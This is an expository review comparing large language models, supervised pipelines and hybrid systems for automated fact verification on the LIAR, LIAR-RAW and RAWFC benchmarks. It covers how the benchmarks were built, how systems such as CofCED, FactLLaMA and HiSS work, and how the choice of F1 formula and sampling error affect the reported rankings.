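# Fact verification by large language models and by supervised pipelines: the limits set by evidence retrieval and hallucination

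## The task, the benchmarks and the kinds of system compared

Claim verification, or fact verification, is the task of assigning a truth label to a statement, usually based on evidence. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes do this by hand. They take a claim from a politician or viral post, look for sources, and publish an article with a rating. The work is slow, and there are far more doubtful claims than people to check them, so researchers have tried to automate all or part of it.

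*Claim Verification in the Age of Large Language Models* (Dmonte, Oruche and colleagues, 2024) describes a full system that first separates claims from opinions, such as "I loved the movie Oppenheimer", and decides which claims deserve a check. The system then looks for an earlier fact-check of the same claim, retrieves documents, selects the relevant sentences, outputs a label and writes a justification. Most research starts with the claim already chosen and covers search, reading, reasoning and the verdict. A verdict here is the truth label a system outputs, from the fixed set that a dataset uses.

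The belief that large language models (LLMs, general-purpose text generators such as OpenAI's GPT series) fall short at fact verification comes from papers published in 2023 and 2024. In these papers, LLMs that received only instructions scored below smaller models trained on labelled claims. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) treat this gap as shown by experiment in *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model*. Others dispute it, including Zhang and Gao (2023), who reported in *Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims* that an instructed GPT-3.5 model scored higher than the best trained system they compared it with on two standard benchmarks.

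### One claim from search to verdict

In June 2016 Priorities USA Action, a political action committee supporting Hillary Clinton, released a thirty-second television ad against Donald Trump. Part of the ad plays two clips of Trump back to back. In the first he says "I love war in a certain way," and in the second he says "including with nukes, yes, including with nukes." The claim to check is that Trump has said he loves war, "including with nukes."

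The first step is search, which here has to find two sources because the clips come from different occasions. In the PolitiFact article on the ad, *Super PAC ad says Trump likes war, even nuclear*, Carroll (2016) traced the first clip to a ninety-minute speech in Iowa on 12 November 2015 and the second to a television interview with Chris Wallace of Fox News on 3 April 2016.

Then someone has to read the passages in context. In Iowa, Trump had been talking about Saddam Hussein, turned to war in general, and added that he loved it only "when we win". In the interview, Wallace was asking about a nuclear arms race on the Korean peninsula, and Trump answered that Japan might be better off defending itself against North Korea, "including with nukes". The second clip is therefore about Japanese weapons and does not continue the first.

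The reasoning step splits the claim into its parts. Trump did say he loves war, with a qualification, but he did not say it of nuclear war. Carroll also weighed his wider record. He had declined to rule out using nuclear weapons, but had called them a last resort and had named proliferation as the biggest problem in the world. She rated the claim Half True, saying the ad lacked context.

A second fact-check, *Ad Suggests Trump Loves Nuclear War* (2016), published by FactCheck.org, relies on the same speech and interview and interprets both the same way, but it gives no rating. It concludes that the ad could leave voters with a false impression, and it quotes the committee's spokesman, who disagreed. Nobody in this exchange disputed what Trump had said or when. The label is a further judgement, and a careful reader could go from the same facts to "mostly false" without making any error about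 the evidence. Some of the mistakes that benchmarks count against automatic systems are probably differences in judgement of this kind.

Zhang and Gao use the same claim to show how an LLM goes wrong. They prompted the model for a chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes out before its answer. The output stated that Trump gave speeches proclaiming his love for war "during his term as the 45th President of the US", and labelled the claim true. Trump made the Iowa remark fourteen months before he took office, and the ad also predates his presidency, so the ad could not have been based on anything from his term. Zhang and Gao call this fact hallucination, an invented statement in the model's reasoning that has no support in the evidence or the world. The output also left out any check of the nuclear half of the claim. This is thought omission, the failure to examine a part of the claim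 on which the verdict depends.

The model had no search engine in that run, but with one it could have failed in other ways. Searching for the whole claim might return the Iowa speech, which on its own appears to support the claim, and miss the interview. Or it might return PolitiFact's own article, and the system could then copy the verdict without assessing the evidence. This is one form of answer leakage, and the other occurs when the published verdict is in the model's training data.

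### LIAR, RAWFC and LIAR-RAW

Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of claims labeled by professional fact-checkers. Researchers train a system on part of each set, tune it on a small part (the validation set), and finally test it on a part it has not seen. Three benchmarks come up repeatedly in the dispute over LLMs.

The oldest of these benchmarks is LIAR. In *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, Wang (2017) collected 12,836 short statements from PolitiFact, most of them made between 2007 and 2016 and about eighteen words long on average. Each has one of six labels: pants-fire, false, barely-true (which PolitiFact now calls "Mostly False"), half-true, mostly-true or true. Wang also included a few statements that PolitiFact had rated on whether a politician had changed position, relabelling "full-flop" (a reversal) as false and "no-flip" as true. To test the labels, Wang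 re-read a sample of PolitiFact's analyses and agreed with the rulings at a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. That is high, though it is easier to agree with a reasoned article than to choose the same one of six labels from scratch.

LIAR records the speaker, party, job and context of each statement and links to PolitiFact's report, but it has no collection of web pages to serve as evidence. A system tested on it either runs its own search or works claim-only, without evidence. Wang's best model, which used the text and the information about the speaker, labelled 27.4% of the test statements correctly, compared with 20.8% for always choosing the most common label.

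Yang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Coarse-to-fine Cascaded Evidence-Distillation Neural Network for Explainable Fake News Detection*, built the other two benchmarks to fill that gap. Earlier datasets with evidence mostly supplied either Wikipedia text or the fact-checker's own article. A new claim has no such article yet, but there are many raw reports, meaning unverified web pages such as news stories, blogs and user comments. For RAWFC, they took 2,012 claims from Snopes, searched Google for keywords from each one and kept the top thirty results. They removed pages that came from fact-checking sites, were published after the fact-check, or had fewer than five or more than 3,000 words.

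They also reduced Snopes's many ratings to three. "Mostly true" and "correct attribution" became true, "mostly false" and "misattributed" became false, and "mixture" and "unproven" became half. So the half class includes both partly true claims and claims that nobody could settle, and a quotation counts as true if the person said it, whether or not its content is true.

LIAR-RAW does the same for PolitiFact claims. Yang and colleagues built it from LIAR-PLUS, a version of LIAR that adds the fact-checker's written justification, by attaching raw reports to each claim.

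| Benchmark | Source of claims | Labels | Claims | Test claims | Raw reports per claim (average) | Sentences per report (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | PolitiFact | 6 | 12,836 | 1,283 | none | none |
| LIAR-RAW | PolitiFact | 6 | 12,590 | 1,251 | 12.3 | 5.5 |
| RAWFC | Snopes | 3 | 2,012 | 200 | 21.0 | 7.4 |

The number of reports per claim varies widely around these averages, from one to thirty. A RAWFC claim has roughly 155 sentences of evidence on average, and a LIAR-RAW claim has fewer than half as many. Wang and colleagues count 62 sentences per claim in LIAR-RAW's training set and 96 in its test set. The text samples that Yang and colleagues print are missing verb endings ("The president have also be criticize"), apparently because of preprocessing.

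Yang and colleagues marked the useful sentences in RAWFC and LIAR-RAW automatically, by how closely their wording and meaning matched the fact-checker's explanation. By this test, a RAWFC claim has 18.4 useful sentences on average and a LIAR-RAW claim has 4.1. Neither dataset has gold evidence, meaning evidence that annotators marked as the right basis for the verdict.

Both datasets are still in use. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses them because the reports predate the official fact-checks, and *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) uses them as standard tests on noisy web text. They are usually contrasted with FEVER, a 2018 dataset of claims that people wrote to be checked against Wikipedia.

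Papers often confuse LIAR with LIAR-RAW. The quickest way to tell them apart is by the size of the test set, which is 1,283 statements in LIAR and 1,251 claims in LIAR-RAW. Zhang and Gao label their results "LIAR" and cite the 2017 paper, but their test set has the same number of claims under every label as LIAR-RAW, and the scores they quote for trained models come from Yang and colleagues' LIAR-RAW experiments. Both sides of their comparison were therefore tested on the same claims. It is misleading, however, to compare a LIAR score, perhaps obtained from the claim alone, with a LIAR-RAW score obtained with a dozen reports per claim. LIAR-PLUS can cause further errors because its evidence comes from the fact-checker's own article. According to *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), that evidence comes from just the last five lines of the article for about half of the dataset.

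Three other sources of claims come up less often. AVeriTeC, which Michael Schlichtkrull, Zhijiang Guo and Andreas Vlachos released in 2023, pairs real-world claims with evidence from the web. SciFact contains scientific claims, which a system checks against the abstracts of research papers. PolitiFact's public archive keeps growing, so researchers can use it to test a model on claims newer than those in any fixed dataset.

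### Precision, recall and macro F1

Suppose a system labels ten claims, of which five are false, three true and two half. It outputs "false" six times, four of them correctly, and "true" four times, two of them correctly. It never outputs "half".

Precision for a label is the share of the system's uses of that label that are correct. For "false" that is four out of six, or 67%. Recall is the share of the claims that really carry the label which the system caught, here four out of five, or 80%. A system can buy recall by using a label for everything, and precision by using it only in the safest cases, so researchers combine the two as F1, their harmonic mean:

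F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so a label needs both to be high to get a high F1 score. Macro F1 is the plain average of all the labels' F1 scores.

| Label | Claims | Times output | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 5 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 80% | 73% |
| True | 3 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 57% |
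| Half | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The system got six of the ten claims right, an accuracy of 60%. Its macro F1 is 43%, because macro F1 weights all three labels equally, including the one the system never used. Some papers compute macro F1 from the averaged precision and recall, which gives slightly different numbers. The review *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025) lists macro-averaged scores as the usual choice for verdicts with more than two labels.

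This weighting has a large effect on LIAR-RAW, where only 86 of the 1,251 test claims (about 7%) are pants-fire, yet that label makes up a sixth of the score. A program that always answered half-true would be right on 21% of the claims but have a macro F1 just under 6%. Scores around 30%, though low, are far above that baseline.

Macro F1 also ignores the order of the labels. PolitiFact rated the Trump claim half-true, and the chain-of-thought output was "true", two steps away on the six-step scale. Macro F1 counts that as a miss, just as it would "mostly true", one step away, or "pants-fire", three steps away. Wang and colleagues also report a measure that accounts for distance, but few comparisons use such a measure.

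### Supervised models, prompted LLMs and hybrid systems

A supervised model, whatever its size, is one whose weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) were trained on labelled claims from the task. CofCED, which Yang and colleagues presented together with RAWFC, is a typical small one. It is built on DistilBERT, a compact language model, and learns from the training claims which reports to keep, which sentences in them matter and which label follows.

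A prompted LLM gets instructions, and perhaps a few examples, but its weights are not trained on the task. Zhang and Gao's prompts contained four labelled claims, followed by the claim to be judged. They still used a little labelled data, drawing the examples from the training set and settling on four after trying one, two, four, six and eight on the validation set.

In a hybrid system, an LLM writes explanations or arguments and a trained model gives the verdict. The L-Defense system of Wang and colleagues first extracts sentences for and against the claim. It then prompts an LLM to explain why the claim is true and, separately, why it is false. A trained encoder, RoBERTa, takes the claim and both explanations as input and outputs the label. For the Trump claim, one explanation might rely on the Iowa speech and the other on the Japanese context of the interview. The encoder would have to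 learn from training examples that a claim is often half-true when both explanations are credible.

Supervised systems differ from prompted ones in being trained on the task, whatever their size. FactLLaMA fine-tunes (trains further) LLaMA, a seven-billion-parameter LLM from Meta, on labelled claims, so it is both an LLM and a supervised model. Wang and colleagues list it in their results under "LLM-based approach", together with versions of ChatGPT that received only a prompt. The fine-tuned model scores well above the prompted ones, so a reader who took the heading to mean "prompting" would misread the table. In the 2026 successor to L-Defense, one LLM writes the arguments and another, fine-tuned LLM judges them and gives the verdict. It is still a hybrid system because the judge was trained on the task.

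The systems in such tables differ in their access to evidence as well as in training. Wang and colleagues ran ChatGPT once on the claim alone and once with all the raw reports, and they list FactLLaMA both with and without evidence from a search engine. Comparing a trained model that has evidence with a prompted one that has none doesn't show how much of the difference in score comes from training and how much from evidence.

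## How a supervised pipeline reaches a verdict

CofCED, which Yang and colleagues built alongside the RAWFC and LIAR-RAW benchmarks, had the best scores on both before LLMs came into use, with a macro F1 of 51% on RAWFC and 29% on LIAR-RAW. It filters search results first by report and then by sentence, and it learns from fact-checkers' work which text to keep. FactLLaMA, from 2023, skips these stages and gives the claim and the search results to a single LLM trained to output the label. Newer systems score higher than both, but these two are simple enough to show the benefits and drawbacks of training on labelled claims.

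### From claim and reports to a label

CofCED first uses DistilBERT to convert the claim and each sentence of every report into its own vector of 768 numbers. The meaning of a sentence often depends on its neighbours, so a bidirectional LSTM (a network that processes a sequence forwards and backwards while carrying a memory of what came before) goes through each report's sentence vectors in order. The system then takes the largest value at each vector position across a report's sentences, which leaves one vector per report.

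To select reports, the system compares each report vector with the claim vector using a matrix of weights learned in training. It converts the results into scores that add up to one and keeps the highest-scoring reports, up to 12 on RAWFC and 18 on LIAR-RAW. Yang and colleagues found that keeping too few reports generally worsened the results, while keeping too many exhausted their hardware's memory. LIAR-RAW claims have only about 12 reports on average, so the limit of 18 removes nothing for many of them. The selector was also much less precise on LIAR-RAW, where 15% of the reports it selected contained a sentence the dataset marks as useful, compared with 84% on RAWFC.

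Sentence selection then works through the remaining reports one at a time and gives each sentence a probability of being useful:

probability = σ(relevance + richness + salience − redundancy)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Relevance compares the sentence with the claim, richness depends on the sentence alone, and salience compares the sentence with its whole report. Redundancy compares the sentence with those already chosen from earlier reports, so a quotation should score lower in the fifth article that carries it than in the first. The threshold is one divided by the number of sentences in the report, so a sentence in a ten-sentence report needs a probability above 0.1.

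One claim in RAWFC is that the Nobel laureate Tasuku Honjo said COVID-19 was "man-made" at a lab in Wuhan. CofCED gave its highest score, 0.9, to a news agency's sentence reporting that Honjo had refuted the claim. It gave 0.6 to a sentence stating that he had no Twitter account, which is relevant because the rumour had spread through an account in his name. Two sentences about Japanese policy and China's future role scored 0.3 and 0.2.

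The classifier is a small neural network that receives three vectors joined end to end, one for the claim, one for the selected sentences and one for all the reports. It outputs a probability for each label, and the most probable label becomes the verdict. Because the third vector includes reports that the selector rejected, the verdict can depend on text that the user never sees. The selected sentences also serve as CofCED's explanation, but the design does not guarantee that they were the reason for the label.

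### What the fact-checker's article supplies in training

During training, CofCED minimises three errors together:

total loss = β₁ × report loss + β₂ × sentence loss + β₃ × verdict loss

Each loss grows as the system gives less probability to the right answer. Yang and colleagues found that with fixed weights (the β values), improving the verdicts made the explanations worse, and vice versa. They therefore recompute the weights during training, giving more weight to tasks whose losses are falling more slowly than the others.

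The report and sentence losses use labels that Yang and colleagues derived from the fact-checker's article. A sentence counts as useful if it passes low thresholds for shared words and word sequences and its cosine similarity, a measure of closeness in meaning with a maximum of 1, is above 0.6. A report counts as useful if it contains such a sentence.

| Information | Where it comes from | In training | At test time |
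|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Snopes or PolitiFact | yes | yes |
| Raw reports | Google search | yes | yes |
| Marks on useful reports and sentences | comparison with the fact-checker's article | yes | no |
| Verdict | the fact-checker's rating | yes | no, except to score the output |

So at test time CofCED has only what a system would have for a new claim. It has learned to find sentences that resemble a fact-checker's writing, which is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for finding good evidence. For instance, fact-checks normally restate the claim, so a web page that merely repeats a rumour could also pass the similarity test. Still, removing the two selectors lowered CofCED's macro F1 by about six points on RAWFC and four on LIAR-RAW.

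### FactLLaMA: one model and a small correction

Cheung and Lam (2023), in *FactLLaMA*, trained the smallest version of LLaMA to write the label as its answer. The input is a single text containing an instruction, the evidence and the claim. They collected the evidence by searching Google for the claim and removing results from fact-checking sites. They write that they also removed pages published before the fact-check. They probably meant "after", since they cite Yang and colleagues' filter as the one they followed, and it removes later pages. If they did keep later pages, some may have repeated the published verdict.

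Adjusting all seven billion weights would have needed about 64 GB of graphics memory, by their estimate. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, which needs about 16 GB. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and learns a correction to it, in the form of two thin matrices multiplied together:

W′ = W + UV

A typical matrix in this model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If U has eight columns and V has eight rows, together they have 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The method relies on the assumption that adapting a model to one task takes only a simple change to what it already does. With so few numbers to learn, 1,612 training claims from RAWFC can be enough.

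Cheung and Lam tested the model untrained, trained on claims alone, and trained on claims with search results. The untrained model's average recall on RAWFC was 33%, the same as giving every claim the same label. Training on claims alone raised its macro F1 from 26% to 54%, and adding search results raised it by only two more points.

Most of the gain therefore came from the labels. Some of it may only reflect learning the required answer format, because the original LLaMA was not trained to follow instructions. The small gain from evidence could also be due to a weak search, as a single query per claim would often miss what a fact-checker found.

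### What a model learns from labelled claims

Labels can teach a model which evidence matters. CofCED learns this directly from sentences marked as evidence, while FactLLaMA is trained only on verdicts and has to learn indirectly which parts of the search results help to predict them. The L-Defense system of Wang and colleagues is also trained without fact-checkers' articles, but it learns to score each sentence for and against a claim. The articles are useful for training an evidence selector, but a system can do without them if it has enough verdicts.

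A model can also learn from the verdicts in its training data where the boundaries between labels lie. An LLM could interpret Trump's Iowa speech and his Fox News interview correctly and still misjudge how much missing context PolitiFact tolerates before "mostly true" becomes "half true", because that threshold is an editorial convention. RAWFC counts unproven claims as "half", which someone who had read only the three label names would probably not guess, but a model trained on 537 examples of "half" might learn it. Even after training, the boundaries are not sharp. FactLLaMA did best on "true" and "pants-fire" and struggled with the three labels from barely-true to mostly-true, which Cheung and Lam attribute to the subjectivity of those ratings.

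The third thing a supervised model learns in training is how often each label occurs. In LIAR-RAW, 8% of the training claims are pants-fire and 21% are half-true, and the test set has nearly the same proportions, so a trained model can use the rarity of pants-fire when it labels a new claim. A prompted LLM lacks this information unless the prompt includes it. RAWFC's labels are almost evenly balanced, so learning their frequencies helps little. Even on LIAR-RAW, it helps accuracy more than macro F1, which penalises a model that hardly ever uses the rare label. LIAR-RAW's proportions also reflect which claims PolitiFact's editors chose to check, and another organisation's would differ.

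### What supervision costs

The most obvious drawback of a supervised pipeline is the training data it requires. Every training claim needs a professional verdict, and CofCED needs a full article for each claim as well. LIAR-RAW has 10,065 training claims only because PolitiFact had been publishing for about a decade. Comparable data often doesn't exist for a new subject or language.

CofCED's explanations are also hard to read because they consist of sentences taken from different web pages. Wang and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate explanations for thirty RAWFC claims on a scale from 1 to 5. CofCED's scored 2.4 for readability and 2.5 for soundness, while explanations that ChatGPT wrote after being given the correct label scored 3.9 on both. This is partly because the dataset is missing verb endings, but CofCED also sometimes chose poor sentences. One claim blamed the Obama administration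 for the shortage of N95 masks in early 2020. Snopes found it partly true because the national stockpile had run down in 2009 and neither administration had refilled it. CofCED extracted a World Health Organization comment about hoarding, a sentence that included the latest death toll, and Obama's advice not to wear masks. None of these mentions the stockpile, and the system labelled the claim false.

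Trained models also transfer poorly to other datasets. Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023), in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, trained the encoder RoBERTa on one dataset at a time and tested it on the others, using eleven datasets on subjects from Wikipedia to climate science. Even with the best available training set for each target, macro F1 was on average about a fifth lower than for a model trained on the target itself. The largest drop was on PubHealth, a set of health claims, from 72% to 22%. A larger training set can make up for a poor match. On one version of SciFact, a model trained on 145,327 claims from FEVER did slightly better than one trained on SciFact's own 868. Pan and colleagues also found that a small amount of training data from the target helped substantially. They left out datasets with graded labels, such as LIAR, because they saw no good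 way to map one scale onto another. CofCED has the same difficulty, since a classifier trained on RAWFC's three labels cannot output LIAR-RAW's six.

A model may learn to judge claims by their wording instead of the evidence, and this is hard to see from a benchmark score. FEVER's annotators wrote many false claims by making small edits to true sentences, often by adding a negation, so a word like "not" helps predict the label. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers given only the claim came close to the best models that also had the evidence. They then built a balanced test set that pairs each claim with one passage that supports it and another that refutes it, so the claim's wording no longer helps predict the label. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) tested BERT,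 a widely used encoder, and found that its accuracy was 87% on FEVER and 75% on the balanced set. Training on about 700 additional balanced examples raised accuracy on the balanced set to 87% but lowered it on FEVER to 79%. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for FEVER recovered some of that loss, giving 85% on FEVER and 82% on the balanced set.

Real political claims don't have these annotation artifacts, but their wording still predicts their labels. In *Entailed Opinion Matters*, Kumar, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained encoders on the claims of RAWFC and LIAR-RAW without any evidence and got a macro F1 of 46% and 24%, only about five points below CofCED on each. Their encoders were larger than CofCED's DistilBERT, so the comparison somewhat favors the claim-only models. CofCED's own ablations never remove all the reports, so they don't show how well it would score on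 the claim alone. Whether the claim or the evidence predicts the label better depends on the source of the claims. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) compared a BERT given only the claim with one given only the evidence. The claim-only model did better on Snopes claims once the evidence no longer revealed the fact-check, but much worse on PolitiFact claims.

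Models can also rely on cues in the evidence. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, found that on political claims, trained models mostly did best when given only the evidence, and that adding the claim made no difference or made them worse. A model that sees only the evidence can't be checking whether it supports the claim. It has presumably learned what search results for false claims tend to look like. This may work well while the test claims resemble the training claims, and give no warning when they no longer do.

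### What has replaced them

Hybrid systems have replaced both designs. L-Defense keeps CofCED's selection of sentences from raw reports and adds LLM-generated arguments for and against the claim. In its successor, G-Defense, Wang and colleagues first use an LLM to split the claim into smaller claims and identify which depend on which. The LLM then generates arguments for and against each smaller claim, and a fine-tuned judge, Google's Flan-T5, assigns the label. Both systems score higher than CofCED and FactLLaMA on RAWFC and LIAR-RAW, and neither needs fact-checkers' articles in training.

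Kumar and colleagues use a similar division of labour and report much higher scores. Their LLM sorts every evidence sentence as supporting or refuting, then writes one justification for each side, and a small encoder learns to predict the verdict from the two justifications. However, they describe their input as the "gold evidence sentences given in the dataset". If these are the sentences that Yang and colleagues marked by comparison with the fact-checker's article, the system has help at test time that CofCED lacked and that no system would have for a new claim. Supervision is also changing. *Veri-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones, whereas CofCED and FactLLaMA learned by matching a fixed label.

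## Who scores higher on LIAR, RAWFC and later benchmarks

Among systems that read only raw reports, the best macro F1 on RAWFC rose from 51% in 2022 to about 65% in 2026, and the best on LIAR-RAW rose from 29% to about 32%. Hybrid systems achieved the top score on both. But two prompted systems have much higher published scores on LIAR, and a third has a higher one on RAWFC, so whether trained or prompted systems are ahead depends on which scores are compared and how each was calculated.

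Zhang and Gao's HiSS prompts GPT-3.5 to split a claim into parts and to search Google when its confidence is low. *Retrieval Augmented Fact Verification by Synthesizing Contrastive Arguments* (Yue, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduces RAFTS, which finds up to ten training claims similar to the new one, retrieves Wikipedia passages, and has an LLM write arguments for both sides before choosing a label. *Recon, Answer, Verify* describes RAV, which prompts an LLM to write questions about the claim, answer them from the evidence and then give a verdict.

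| System | Year | Source of the verdict | Evidence | F1 formula | RAWFC | LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CofCED | 2022 | trained DistilBERT | raw reports | macro F1 | 51.07 | 28.93 |
| HiSS | 2023 | prompted GPT-3.5 | Google results | F1 of averages | 53.9 | 37.5 |
| FactLLaMA | 2023 | trained LLaMA 7B | none | macro F1 | 53.76 | 29.98 |
| FactLLaMA with search | 2023 | trained LLaMA 7B | Google results | macro F1 | 55.65 | 30.44 |
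| GPT-3.5 | 2024 | prompted GPT-3.5 | none | macro F1 | 44.43 | 25.11 |
| GPT-3.5 with reports | 2024 | prompted GPT-3.5 | all raw reports | macro F1 | 39.31 | 21.90 |
| RAFTS | 2024 | prompted GPT-3.5 | Wikipedia | F1 of averages | 57.3 | 42.0 |
| L-Defense | 2024 | trained RoBERTa, reading GPT-3.5's arguments | raw reports | macro F1 | 61.20 | 30.53 |
| RAV | 2025 | prompted phi-4 | fact-checkers' explanations | macro F1 | 67.53 | 29.33 |
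| G-Defense | 2026 | trained Flan-T5, reading GPT-3.5's arguments | raw reports | macro F1 | 64.31 | 31.55 |

The belief that LLMs perform worse than supervised pipelines is based largely on comparisons like the one between CofCED and the two plain GPT-3.5 rows, which come from Wang and colleagues' 2024 experiments. On RAWFC, GPT-3.5 scored about seven points below CofCED when it was given only the claim, and twelve points below when it was also given every report. Later trained and hybrid systems widened the gap on RAWFC, but on LIAR-RAW they gained less than three points in four years.

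RAV's score on RAWFC is hard to compare with the others because its evidence is the explanation that the fact-checker wrote. The LLM starts with a professional's reasoning and doesn't have to search for evidence. Kumar and colleagues' hybrid, which scored 0.88 on RAWFC, probably had similar help. RAV's developers also describe LIAR-RAW as a five-label dataset, so they seem to have merged "pants-fire" with "false", as they did in their own PolitiFact dataset. That should make the task easier, but RAV scored only 29.33 on LIAR-RAW.

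Changes to RAV's design also shifted its scores by more than most of the gaps between systems in the table. With Llama 3.1 70B in place of phi-4, it scored 59.19 on RAWFC and 25.40 on LIAR-RAW. A variant in which the same LLM wrote all its questions at once, with a majority vote over three attempts, scored 71.69 and 36.29.

The newest of these LLMs, phi-4 and Llama 3.1, date from 2024. Wang and colleagues kept GPT-3.5 as the main LLM in their 2026 paper so that any gain would come from their framework and not from a better model. That is reasonable for testing a framework, but the results don't show how a frontier model of late 2026 would do on the same claims.

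### Two formulas for F1

The papers behind CofCED, FactLLaMA, L-Defense and G-Defense report the usual macro F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores. With L labels, and with Pᵢ and Rᵢ for the precision and recall of label i:

macro F1 = (1/L) × Σ 2PᵢRᵢ / (Pᵢ + Rᵢ)

Zhang and Gao average first. They take the mean precision P and the mean recall R over all the labels, and then the harmonic mean of those two numbers:

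F1 of averages = 2PR / (P + R)

Zhang and Gao present the F1 of averages, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, as the measure that Yang and colleagues used for CofCED, but it doesn't reproduce the CofCED results. On RAWFC, CofCED's precision of 52.99 and recall of 50.99 give an F1 of averages of 52.0, while Yang and colleagues reported 51.07. Zhang and Gao list CofCED at 52.0, so the comparison within their paper is consistent. Yue and colleagues also use the F1 of averages for RAFTS. Its precision of 0.471 and recall of 0.379 on LIAR have a harmonic mean of 0.420, which is the F1 they report. The developers of RAV, however, mix the two measures by listing HiSS's 37.5 next to CofCED's 28.93 in a column headed macro F1.

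The F1 of averages is never lower than macro F1. To see why, take any precision p and recall r, and any number t between 0 and 1. Then

t²p + (1 − t)²r − pr/(p + r) = (tp − (1 − t)r)² / (p + r)

The right-hand side is a square divided by a positive number, so it can't be negative. A label's F1, which is 2pr/(p + r), is therefore at most 2t²p + 2(1 − t)²r, and the two are equal when t = r/(p + r). We can use the same t = R/(P + R) for every label, where P and R are the averaged precision and recall. Averaging over the labels then shows that macro F1 is at most 2t²P + 2(1 − t)²R, which for this t equals the F1 of averages.

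The two formulas agree only if the ratio of precision to recall is the same for every label. That ratio equals the number of claims that carry the label divided by the number of times the system outputs it. So the formulas agree when a system uses each label as often as it occurs, and they give different results when it overuses some labels and neglects others. An invented example with two labels shows how large the difference can be.

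| | Output "false" | Output "true" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false claims | 100 | 0 |
| 100 true claims | 80 | 20 |

This system calls nearly everything false. For "false", its precision is 56%, its recall 100% and its F1 71%. For "true", its precision is 100%, its recall 20% and its F1 33%. Averaging the two F1 scores gives a macro F1 of 52%. The other formula averages precision and recall across the two labels first, to 78% and 60%, and then takes their harmonic mean. That gives 68%, about fifteen points higher for the same 200 verdicts.

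The gap is smaller for the published systems, but it affects the comparison between prompted and trained ones. FactLLaMA, L-Defense and G-Defense gain less than half a point on RAWFC when their scores are recalculated as the F1 of averages. Claim-only GPT-3.5 gains almost four, from 44.4 to 48.2. It presumably overused some labels, which a model trained on RAWFC's balanced claims would learn not to do. Zhang and Gao got 48.5 from an older version of GPT-3.5 with four examples and no evidence, so the two papers' results for plain prompting on RAWFC differ by only 0.3 points after the recalculation, down from about four.

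The choice of F1 formula can also change a ranking. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most of the six older trained systems they list did worse than claim-only GPT-3.5. On RAWFC, GPT-3.5 beats four of the six by the F1 of averages, but by macro F1, the measure they use, it beats one by a third of a point and ties with another.

The next table compares the main systems using scores recalculated in the same way from their published precision and recall. It omits RAV, whose developers report only an F1. Averaged recall is useful because it doesn't depend on which F1 formula is used.

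| System | RAWFC, F1 of averages | RAWFC, averaged recall | LIAR-RAW, F1 of averages | LIAR-RAW, averaged recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with reports | 42.1 | 45.1 | 26.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-3.5, claim only | 48.2 | 48.6 | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| CofCED | 52.0 | 51.0 | 29.5 | 29.6 |
| HiSS | 53.9 | 54.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 |
| FactLLaMA with search | 55.8 | 55.5 | 32.3 | 32.1 |
| RAFTS | 57.3 | 52.6 | 42.0 | 37.9 |
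| L-Defense | 61.4 | 61.0 | 31.4 | 32.2 |
| G-Defense | 64.8 | 64.5 | 32.3 | 31.6 |

HiSS's lead on LIAR-RAW looks much less impressive in this table. HiSS beats CofCED by eight points on the F1 of averages but by less than two on recall, where FactLLaMA, L-Defense and G-Defense all score slightly higher than HiSS. Almost all of the lead comes from averaged precision, which is 46.8 for HiSS and 29.5 for CofCED.

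A system can get high averaged precision on this dataset even if it misses nearly all the claims with a given label. If it outputs "pants-fire" for just two of the 1,251 test claims and is right both times, its precision for that label is 100%, which contributes almost seventeen points to the average over six labels. But it has missed 84 of the 86 pants-fire claims, so its F1 for the label is under 5%. Zhang and Gao's published averages don't show whether something like this happened with HiSS, so its exact macro F1 can't be calculated from them. It is at most 37.5 and could be several points lower.

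RAFTS's result on LIAR is a stronger case for prompting, because its averaged recall is also almost six points above that of any other system in the table. However, Yue and colleagues cite the original 2017 LIAR dataset for their test claims but compare their results with trained systems' LIAR-RAW scores, so the two sides may not have been tested on exactly the same claims. RAFTS also needs nearly as much labelled data as a supervised model. Although it does not train the LLM's weights on the task, it searches the whole labelled training set for similar claims each time it gives a verdict. On RAWFC, its recall is lower than HiSS's, and its higher F1 comes entirely from higher precision.

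### Sampling error on 200 claims

RAWFC has only 200 test claims, so luck in which claims ended up there has a large effect. If a system would be right on half of all the claims it might ever see, the standard error of its accuracy on 200 of them is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 3.5 percentage points

and in 95% of such samples its accuracy would fall within about 7 points either way of the true value. Macro F1 has no formula this simple, but its error should be of a similar size.

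RAWFC's test set has 66 or 67 claims for each label, so averaged recall is nearly the same as accuracy and can be converted into a number of correct claims. GPT-3.5, given only the claim, got about 97 of the 200 right, CofCED 102, RAFTS 105, HiSS 109, FactLLaMA with search 111, L-Defense 122 and G-Defense 129. CofCED got only about five more claims right than GPT-3.5, but its macro F1 was almost seven points higher, mostly because GPT-3.5 distributed its predictions badly across the labels.

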